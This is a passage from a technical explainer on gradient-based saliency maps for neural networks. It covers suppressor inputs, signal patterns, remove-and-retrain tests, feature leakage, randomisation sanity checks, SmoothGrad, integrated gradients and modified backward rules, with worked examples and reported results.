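The class $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is random noise independent of the class. The second input measures only the noise, so predicting the class from $x_2$ alone is no better than guessing. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ is always right. For example, if $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1.

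An input like $x_2$ is a suppressor. It is independent of the class, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. A map of absolute gradients would show $x_1$ and $x_2$ as equally bright, and a reader who assumed that bright inputs are informative about the class would be wrong about $x_2$.

The suppressor $x_2$ can even have a larger weight than $x_1$, the only informative input. Wilming and colleagues show that the best possible classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of $x_1$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs and $c$ is the correlation between the noise terms. If $c = 0.9$ and $s_1 = 3s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large in magnitude. Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs would therefore not solve the problem.

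Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a medical example. A model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain may do best if it also uses a noise probe in an unaffected part. An explanation may then highlight both parts, although only one is related to the seizures. Something similar could happen in photographs, where a network can use a patch of background to correct for the lighting on the object.

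### Weights and signal patterns

The weights that recover a signal from the inputs can differ from the signal pattern, which measures how strongly the signal appears in each input. In the example, the weights are $(1,-1)$ but the pattern is $(1,0)$, because $z$ appears only in $x_1$.

Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people should interpret the pattern of a linear model instead of its weights. As Wilming and colleagues explain, one can compute the pattern as the covariance between each input and the model's output, which equals the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights. If $z$ has variance 1 and $\eta$ has variance $v$,

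$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor gets zero, however strong the noise is.

In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. For a linear model, PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern, which again gives $(1,0)$ here. Gjølbye and colleagues note that both methods have shown weaknesses on non-linear problems with suppressors.

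Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the values that many popular explanation methods assign in their two-input problem. The gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero value when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's output on altered copies of the input, does too. The methods that give the suppressor a value of zero all use the statistics of the training data.

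The gradient can't do this, because it depends only on the model. Suppose that in another dataset $x_2$ equals $-z$ plus noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ would still have the gradient $(1,-1)$, although $x_2$ is now informative. No method that uses only the model could distinguish the two cases.

### Is the weight wrong?

One can reply that the model does use $x_2$. If $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 1, as the weight implies. If we delete $x_2$ from the model, the output becomes $z + \eta$ and the model starts making mistakes. On this view, the weight is faithful, and the reader is wrong to infer from the model's response to an input that the input carries information about the class.

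Wilming and colleagues think that people who are told a feature is important routinely conclude that it is statistically associated with the class. They therefore propose a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it has such an association. The gradient fails this standard, and so do tests that delete an input and measure how much the predictions worsen, which many researchers treat as the best measure of faithfulness.

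Patterns, in contrast, can mark an input that the model doesn't use. If we add a third input, $x_3 = z + \nu$, where $\nu$ is separate noise, and leave the model as $x_1 - x_2$, the covariance between $x_3$ and the output is 1. This is the same as for $x_1$, so the pattern marks both inputs equally. But $x_3$ has a weight of zero, so changing it doesn't affect the output.

A neurologist trying to locate the seizures needs the pattern, and an engineer checking what happens if the noise probe fails needs the weights. The reply is correct about faithfulness, but the map is still hard to read because the weights alone don't show which inputs are suppressors.

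### A local version of the pattern

A linear model has one pattern for the whole dataset, but the weights of a ReLU network differ between regions. Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which computes a separate pattern for each input. It starts with a linear approximation of the network around that input, such as the one given by the gradient. It then computes the covariance between each input feature and the approximation's output, giving more weight to training examples close to the input. The method uses this output instead of the true labels because covariance with the labels would explain the task rather than the network.

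Their toy example has three independent hidden quantities, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, and the inputs

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

In this example, $x_1 = s_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 - x_3$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The feature $x_3$ is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model remove noise from $x_1$ and $x_2$. The function $f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers $s_1 s_2$ exactly, and its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor has the largest value. PatternLocal's values are proportional to $(-1, 2, 0)$, with zero for the suppressor.

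However, this result uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the training examples are spread almost evenly in every direction, so the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. The calculation then returns a multiple of the gradient, including its nonzero entry for the suppressor. The neighbourhood must therefore be large enough to capture how noise is correlated across inputs, but small enough for the linear approximation to hold. In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's average value was close to zero.

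PatternLocal was also tested on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images that each show one or two simple block shapes in noise. The shapes determine the class, so the informative pixels are known. In some versions the noise is smooth, which makes neighbouring pixels similar and turns background pixels into suppressors. On non-linear tasks, PatternLocal's maps for a fully connected network were generally closer to the true shapes than those of the other methods. However, when the noise was smooth and the shapes could move and rotate, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods but was no better, and sometimes worse, than two simple edge detectors, which ignore the network.

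Edge detectors find these shapes easily because their outlines are sharp. Artificial lesions in brain scans have softer edges, and the edge detectors failed to find them in the published examples. On these scans, the areas PatternLocal highlighted matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

The scores measure how well a map locates information about the class, so a map that accurately showed a network using background pixels to cancel noise would lose points. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on images where they knew the right answer, which is impossible for most real photographs. They warn that PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the input and may fail when images aren't aligned with each other, which is usually the case for photographs but not for scans.

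### Removing pixels and retraining

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph carry information about its class. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) estimated this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The test uses a map to rank the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map ranks the informative pixels first, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

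They used a ResNet-50 and three sets of photographs: ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of objects, and two smaller sets, one of birds and one of food. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. For comparison, they ranked the pixels at random and with an edge detector.

Hooker and colleagues tested a network that classified 76.68% of the ImageNet test images correctly. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, not from a lack of information.

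The three basic methods, including the gradient, did no better than the random ranking. Removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. The edge detector also did at least as well as the gradient.

When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking the pixels, the ranking became slightly better than random. Squaring removes the sign, which brings the ranking closer to the absolute-value maps people usually draw. The claim that gradients are worse than random therefore applies to the signed ranking, and it is fairer to describe ordinary gradient maps as barely better than random.

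Even that result may partly reflect the redundancy of photographs. A missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a new network can make up for many scattered gaps. Removing the top pixels of a speckled map leaves such gaps, whichever pixels the original network relied on. The rankings that did far better than random used either squared gradients or the variance of the gradients, combined over noisy copies of each image. Deleting their top-ranked pixels tended to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test, so a coarse map may score well partly because it is coarse.

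Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show why retraining is needed. Only four of the 16 inputs contained the class signal, and they ranked the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, but with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the informative inputs. They concluded that without retraining, the test had given a bad ranking a good score.

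But the formula adds the same source of noise to all 16 inputs, in different amounts. The 12 uninformative inputs are therefore suppressors, and the original model used them to cancel the noise. The drop without retraining correctly showed that this model relied on them. Retraining instead measured what a model could do with the remaining data, and the four informative inputs were enough to cancel the noise.

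### Comparing the top and bottom of the ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that inputs with larger absolute gradients are more relevant to a network's prediction than inputs with smaller ones. They argue that Hooker and colleagues' test is insufficient for this because it considers only one end of the ranking. Their own score, DiffROAR, compares both ends:

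$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top}}(k) - A_{\text{bottom}}(k).$$

To find $A_{\text{top}}(k)$, they keep the $k$% of pixels with the largest absolute gradients in each image and set the rest to zero. They then train a new network on these altered images and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. For $A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$, they keep the $k$% with the smallest absolute gradients instead. A positive score supports the assumption, a negative score contradicts it, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

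They computed this score for values of $k$ from 5% to 100% and averaged it over five runs. The four datasets were photographs of house numbers (SVHN), pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes (ImageNet-10). The table gives the results for networks with standard training.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive for every $k$ below 100% |
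| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | No better than a random ranking for most $k$ |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% |

The negative scores are surprising because they mean that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. If the pixels were merely redundant, networks trained on either set should do equally well, and the score should be close to zero.

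Shah and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them. These networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and the scores rose with the size of the alterations used in training. For one such network trained on SVHN, the top 5% of pixels gave an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the bottom 5% did.

They repeated the experiment with different training settings and with random noise in place of the zeros, and the findings held. They also tested three more types of network, which with 20% of the pixels kept scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training. Shah and colleagues say that standard networks can "grossly violate" the assumption. That fits their two ResNets, but the SVHN network satisfied the assumption, and two of the three additional networks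 scored slightly above zero. The gap between standard and adversarially trained networks was more consistent.

The new networks may learn from the positions of the remaining pixels as well as their values. Those positions depend on the original network's gradient, so they could reveal something about the class. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the test assumes the new network learns the same features as the original. Earlier work suggests that networks with the same design tend to learn similar features, but nobody can check this for these datasets because their informative pixels are not known.

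### An image with an empty half

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

A fully connected network and a ResNet18 each classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, which is good evidence that the networks didn't rely on the block. But the gradient maps highlighted the null block as well as the digit. After adversarial training, the maps highlighted only the digit.

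Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's changing position was responsible. Since a digit can appear in either half, the network has to respond to digit-like strokes in both. The gradient for an image with the digit at the bottom could also show how the network would respond to strokes at the top. They call this feature leakage, because features that matter in other images show up in the gradient for this one.

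The idea was tested by training new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps of these networks highlighted the digit and not the null block, even without adversarial training. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten. The effect disappeared when the suspected cause, the digit's varying position, was removed, which is strong evidence for feature leakage in BlockMNIST. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where objects can appear in many positions and the background varies.

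They also considered whether the poor maps might be left over from the networks' initial random weights. This seems unlikely, because on the four ordinary datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block on BlockMNIST. Occlusion covers part of the image and reruns the network, so feature leakage is not just a side effect of looking at very small changes.

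As with the random patches, the gradient itself was correct, since the logit can change with the null block even if no prediction changes. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight. They are concerned that people who use these maps to find which parts of a particular image mattered would conclude that the square pattern did.

The null block also differs from a suppressor, because deleting it barely affected the model's predictions, whereas deleting a suppressor makes them worse.

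### A proof of feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simpler setting. In the smallest version, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign gives the class. The other nine are zero, so the last five positions never contain a signal.

The sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ gives the right answer for every input. Its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the last five, whichever position holds the signal. The gradient is correctly zero at the positions that never matter, but it can't show which of the first five matters for a given input.

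No linear model can avoid this, but a ReLU network can. For example,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\big]$$

also classifies every input correctly. At a position that holds zero, both units are off, so its gradient is 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else.

The theorem concerns max-margin classifiers among networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. A max-margin classifier has the highest possible worst-case score for a given overall size of the weights. Earlier work shows that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier of this kind. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size at every position where the signal could appear and is zero everywhere else. The proof also allows each position to be a block of several numbers with a little noise.

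The example suggests one reason training might lead to the leaking solution. A signal of 1 produces a score of 1 with the plain sum but only 0.5 with the thresholds, so the thresholds reduce the margin.

The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. Training might not find it, and real networks have finitely many units. Still, when Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number version, the gradients were equally large at all five positions where the signal could appear. After adversarial training, the same networks had large gradients only at the signal's actual position.

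### Randomising the network

A much weaker requirement is that a map should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the pixels, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

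"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps change when a network's weights are randomized or when the network is trained on random labels. The tests used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothes. The gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

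After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the signs of the values had stopped matching those in the original maps almost immediately. The outline came from the photograph, which both methods multiply into the map.

A linear model shows why the gradient passes. Its gradient is its list of weights, so random weights produce a map of random noise. In a convolutional network, though, the architecture alone can produce some visible structure. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies one 3×3 filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a uniform area they are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant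 there. Near an edge the combination is different, so the edge can show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. A recognisable outline is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of these tests depend on the data. It trains different networks to classify different objects in the same images. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass with these tasks, so it concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other. Both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, but BlockMNIST shows that this doesn't always happen.

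### Passing one test and failing another

The gradient passes the randomisation tests but does badly when researchers remove pixels and retrain. A small change to the first example shows how both results can be true of a perfectly accurate gradient. Let

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta/2,$$

where $\eta$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The perfect model is now $x_1 - 2x_2$, so the gradient is $(1,-2)$ and ranks the suppressor first. If we replace the weights with random numbers, the gradient changes to those numbers, so it passes the randomisation test.

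Hooker and colleagues' test removes one of the two inputs and trains a new model on the other. A model trained on $x_1$ alone can reach 84% accuracy, while a model trained on $x_2$ alone reaches 50%. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, so the test removes $x_2$, which leaves an accuracy of 84%. Removing an input at random leaves 67% on average, so the gradient does worse than random on this test. Its DiffROAR score is 50 − 84 = −34 percentage points.

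No one has shown that suppressors cause the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, but the example shows that a map can score low without misrepresenting the network. The randomisation tests check whether a map depends on the weights, while the retraining tests check whether its highest-ranked inputs are the most informative ones, so a map can pass the first and fail the second.

Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights would produce a different map whenever the weights changed, so it would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests without explaining anything. These tests can rule out a method for tasks such as finding faults in a network, but they can't show that it is suitable for those tasks.

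Retraining has a different limitation, which Hooker and colleagues discuss. The network they evaluate is not the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original network may have ignored those pixels, or it may have relied on them while the new network found the same information elsewhere. Testing several levels of removal can reveal some of this redundancy, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone, but it can't show which copy the original network used.

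Finding that out requires changing the input and rerunning the original network, as Shah and colleagues did when they blanked the null block. This worked well in BlockMNIST because black pixels are normal in images of handwritten digits. In photographs, blanking pixels can disrupt the network's output just because the image is unlike its training data, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve.

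## Experiments that smooth or replace the gradient

Many researchers have tried to make gradient maps clearer without changing the network, either by averaging gradients from several inputs or by altering the rules of the backward pass. The resulting maps no longer show the gradient of the score at a single image, so readers need to know what they show instead.

### SmoothGrad and the blurred score

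SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to an image several times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla s(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each input number gets its own Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $s_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[s(x+\epsilon)]$ be the average score over all possible noisy copies, which is a blurred version of the score. A ReLU network's score has no jumps and its slope is bounded, so we can average and differentiate in either order:

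$$\nabla s_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla s(x+\epsilon)].$$

With enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the network's score averaged over the noise. This averaged score may behave differently from the network itself.

The two-input network from the earlier proofs has local weights of $(1,3)$ at $(2,1)$, and the nearest boundary is 0.71 away. The table shows SmoothGrad's output at that point with unlimited noisy copies of the input.

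| Noise $\sigma$ | Copies outside the region | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | (1.00, 3.00) |
| 0.5 | 8% | (0.84, 3.15) |
| 2 | 51% | (−0.20, 3.24) |

Averaging the gradient over noise that stays inside the linear region leaves it unchanged. With $\sigma = 2$, the first component of the averaged gradient becomes negative. This is correct for the score averaged over the noise, which falls slightly when $x_1$ rises, but the network's own score rises.

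Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically moves an input about $\sigma$ towards or away from any given boundary, however many dimensions the input has. In the small digit classifiers that Hanin and Rolnick measured, the nearest boundary was 0.002 to 0.008 away on average. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) follows the usual advice and sets the noise to 10% of the pixel range, more than ten times that distance. With this much noise, a SmoothGrad map describes a neighbourhood that probably contains a great many regions.

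Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that sharp changes in the gradient cancel only if the noisy copies of the image reach many different linear regions. Too little noise leaves the speckle in place, and too much produces a map that has little to do with the image. They suggest tuning the noise separately for each image, but then the maps for two images describe versions of the score blurred by different amounts.

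*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats the averaging as a filter. If part of the score rises and falls like $\sin(\omega x)$ as a pixel value $x$ changes, averaging multiplies that part by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which almost removes fast changes while preserving slow ones.

These waves are in the score as pixel values change, whereas FORGrad filters out waves across the picture. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad would leave its speckled map unchanged. If averaging cleans up a map, some of the speckle must have differed between nearby inputs, which supports the explanation based on jumps in the gradient. Any speckle that remains may be a stable part of the network's response or sampling error. With 50 copies, the random error is still about 14% ($1/\sqrt{50}$)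 of the typical variation between copies.

### Integrated gradients and the reference image

Integrated gradients explain the difference in score between the image $x$ and a reference image $z$. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from $z$ to $x$ and multiplies the result by the difference between the images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,z) = (x_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(z + t(x-z)\big)\,dt.$$

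At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs $i$, of $(x_i - z_i)$ times the slope for input $i$. Integrating this rate from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives the total change in the score, so the values satisfy completeness: $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = s(x) - s(z)$.

For a ReLU network, the integral is an average of the local weights in each region the line crosses, in proportion to the share of the line in that region. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the worked network has weights of $(-1,1)$ for the first third and $(1,3)$ for the rest, so the averages are 1/3 and 7/3. Multiplying these by the changes in the two inputs, 2 and 1, gives 0.67 and 2.33, which add up to the change in the score, 3.

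Software samples the line at a limited number of points. With 50 steps, the formula that Goh and colleagues use gives 0.72 and 2.36, which sum to 3.08. Comparing the sum with the actual change in score is therefore a useful check on the calculation, but not on whether the reference was a sensible choice.

With $(1,1)$ as the reference, the same input gets values of 1 and 0. The second value is 0 because the second coordinate is the same at both ends of the line. People often use a black reference for photographs, which also gives black pixels a value of 0. Goh and colleagues found that maps with this reference mostly failed to highlight dark objects. They also point out that black images, and the random noise that some people use instead, are unlike the network's usual inputs. They suspect that no reference suits every image while staying close to the data.

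The attributions also depend on the path, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a separate choice from the reference. If we go from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ by raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the score is still 0 at $(2,0)$, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 3. The attributions add up to the whole change in score on both paths, but the split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ differs.

Averaging along a line doesn't remove all the speckle. To find out why, Myana and colleagues tracked the score along the line for 100 photographs. It was nearly flat at first, changed quickly and then levelled off. They argue that spikes in the gradient over the flat parts add noise to the map. Their own method divides the change in score at each step among the pixels, giving pixel $i$ the share

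$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\tau$ is a setting. The shares add up to 1, so the values are still complete. But when the score rises, every pixel gets a positive share, even if its own change lowered the score.

On average, the maps were about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method, but only 0.44% better on three tests of fidelity. A map can be complete and stable without being informative. If $\tau$ is very large, for example, every pixel gets the same share, whatever the image.

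Goh and colleagues avoid a fixed reference with a method called SmoothTaylor. It averages $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial s(z)/\partial x_i$ over noisy copies $z$ of the image. They report less noisy maps than integrated gradients gave, and the highlighted areas had more effect on the score when they replaced them with random values. But for Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that the average equals

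$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 s_\sigma}{\partial x_i^2}(x).$$

The map therefore shows how much the slope of the blurred score changes. If all the copies stay in one linear region, every value is zero on average, however steep the score is.

### Changing the backward rule

The ordinary backward pass lets a derivative from the layer above through a ReLU if the unit is on. Under other rules, whether it passes also depends on the derivative's value. The table shows what four rules do at $(2,1)$, where the three units output 2, 1 and 0 and receive derivatives of 2, −1 and 3.

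| Rule | Lets the derivative through if | Values at (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The unit is on | (1, 3) |
| Deconvolution | The derivative is positive | (−1, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | Both are true | (2, 2) |
| Rectified gradient, threshold 0 | The unit's output times the derivative exceeds the threshold | (2, 2), before the final step |

Deconvolution passes the derivative through the third unit even though that unit is off, so it gets the sign wrong for $x_1$. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit, which is on and lowers the score by 1. It discards any evidence against the class that passes through a unit that is on and lowers the score.

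With one hidden layer, guided backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the smaller network left after removing every unit with a negative output weight. Here, that network is $2h_1 + 3h_3$. In deeper networks, the derivative that reaches a unit can be positive for one image and negative for another, so the maps generally don't describe any single smaller network.

Kim and colleagues designed the rectified gradient to remove features that contribute little to the score. Each layer has its own threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the products of output and derivative. The final step multiplies the result by the image and discards negative values, which gives $(4,2)$ in the example. Kim and colleagues prove that a threshold of zero gives the same map as guided backpropagation followed by this final step.

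The percentile strongly affects the picture. In photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most units output zero, so the threshold stayed near zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that these spots may have influenced the decision most. However, a high threshold always leaves a small, tidy set of pixels, and it removes many weak effects that could add up to a large one.

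Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests, and Kim and colleagues cite a proof that it partly reconstructs the image instead of explaining the decision. They argue that the proof doesn't apply to their own method, which violates two of the proof's assumptions. Their method could still reconstruct the image for other reasons, but they offer some direct evidence that it doesn't. When small alterations to an image changed the network's answer, the method's maps changed too.

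### Soft pullbacks

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) treats a network as multiplying each input by a matrix that depends on that input, so that $f(x) = W(x)x$ if biases are ignored. To explain one output, it multiplies the transpose of this matrix by a list $u$ that selects the output, which gives the pullback $W(x)^\top u$. For smooth activations and attention, computing the pullback means holding the gates and attention weights fixed, as Golden did with language models. For ReLU and max-pooling layers, the pullback is exactly the gradient, so the pullback alone can't make a ReLU network's map any clearer.

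The improvement for these networks comes from a second change. In the backward pass only, Satkiewicz and colleagues replace a ReLU's gate, which is 0 or 1, with

$$\Phi(z/\tau),$$

where $z$ is the pre-activation, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is 0.6. A unit just below zero then passes back almost half of its derivative. Max-pooling similarly shares the derivative among all the values in a group and gives most of it to the largest. The forward pass and the network's answers stay the same.

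The formula treats each pre-activation as varying normally around its current value $z$ with standard deviation $\tau$, so $\Phi(z/\tau)$ is the probability that the unit is on. In the worked network, the soft gates at $(2,1)$ are about 1.00, 0.95 and 0.05, and the map is $(0.90, 3.09)$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.42$ and unlimited copies would give exactly the same map, because the network has one hidden layer and its units' weight vectors all have the same length.

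In deeper networks, the soft gates match an average over nearby inputs only if the pre-activations vary independently, which Satkiewicz and colleagues explicitly assume. The map also combines gates from a smoothed network with pre-activations from the original one, so it is generally not the exact gradient of either. An input that affects only inactive units can get a non-zero value even though a small change to it does not affect the score.

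The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG and the attention-based PVT. They compared the gradient with the soft pullback in four procedures: the plain map, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad (which adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the image) and an ascent procedure that repeatedly moves the image in the direction of the map. The table shows the average scores for the plain gradient, then for the soft pullback.

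| Test | ResNet50 | VGG | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 → 6.0 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 8.9 → 6.3 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.634 → 0.746 | 0.544 → 0.614 | 0.557 → 0.617 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.241 → 0.389 | 0.457 → 0.606 | 0.105 → 0.119 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.275 → 0.420 | 0.316 → 0.375 | 0.185 → 0.164 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.952 → 0.119 | 0.898 → 0.212 | 1.034 → 1.066 |

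Infidelity is the squared error in using the rescaled map to predict how the logit changes when random values replace square patches of the image. Focus measures how much of the map falls on photographs of the target class in a mosaic of several photographs. The two correlations compare the map's values with the effect of altering parts of the image, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes under slight noise.

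There were 60 comparisons, covering three networks, four procedures and five tests. The pullback was better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. It was better in all 24 comparisons for infidelity and focus and in 11 of the 12 for sensitivity, but in only 11 of the 24 for the two correlations.

The pullback did better in 33 of 40 comparisons for ResNet50 and VGG, where only the softening can make a difference. It did better in 13 of 20 for PVT, but Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't soften anything in PVT, so the gains there come from not differentiating through the gates, attention weights and normalisation.

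The infidelity result is good evidence that the soft pullback predicts the effect of replacing patches better than the gradient does. But for changes that stay inside a linear region, the logit's gradient has zero infidelity.

The correlation tests are harder to interpret. Satkiewicz and colleagues found that SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients on the faithfulness correlation for all three networks. But Myana and colleagues, who deleted or restored pixels in ranked order, found that it did worse on all three of their fidelity tests for all six of their networks. The results may differ because Satkiewicz and colleagues altered whole patches in their correlation test, which may favour smoother maps.

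The ascent procedure, PullbackAscent, takes five steps and shows the resulting change in the image. It had the lowest infidelity of any method on all three networks. In a version with ten steps and "ostrich" as the target, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. These features are easy to recognise, but they show what would make the network more likely to label the image "ostrich". A person who wants to know why the network produced its original label could mistake them for evidence in the photograph.

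The maps from PullbackAscent were also less specific to one class. For ResNet50, the average correlation between the map for the true class and the map for a randomly chosen other class was 0.21, compared with 0.002 for ascent along the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues left this test out of the 60 comparisons. They suggest the maps correlate because the classes share visual features, which is plausible but untested.

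They acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for judging explanations, that they tested only image classifiers and that their method doesn't account for biases. The method also uses one temperature, $\tau$, for all layers of the same type. Changing the temperature improves some scores and worsens others. Lowering it for max-pooling, for example, improved the infidelity score but made the maps less stable and less focused on the target class.

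### Expected frequency and smoother ReLUs

Mehrpanah and colleagues try to measure both how complex a map is and how much faithfulness a clearer map gives up. To measure complexity, they break the map into waves, as Muzellec and colleagues did, and compute the average frequency, weighted by the power of each wave:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. The more speckled the map, the higher its expected frequency. They first replace each value in the map with its rank, so only the order of the pixels counts.

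Their theory predicts that if neighbouring pixels are similar, as in photographs, a network whose score changes more sharply with pixel values has more of this speckle in its gradient. But the proof treats the network as a kernel method, a simpler kind of model, and considers only one training image at a time, so the experiments are better evidence about trained networks.

In the main experiment, they trained networks that differed only in their activation function, the softplus:

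$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

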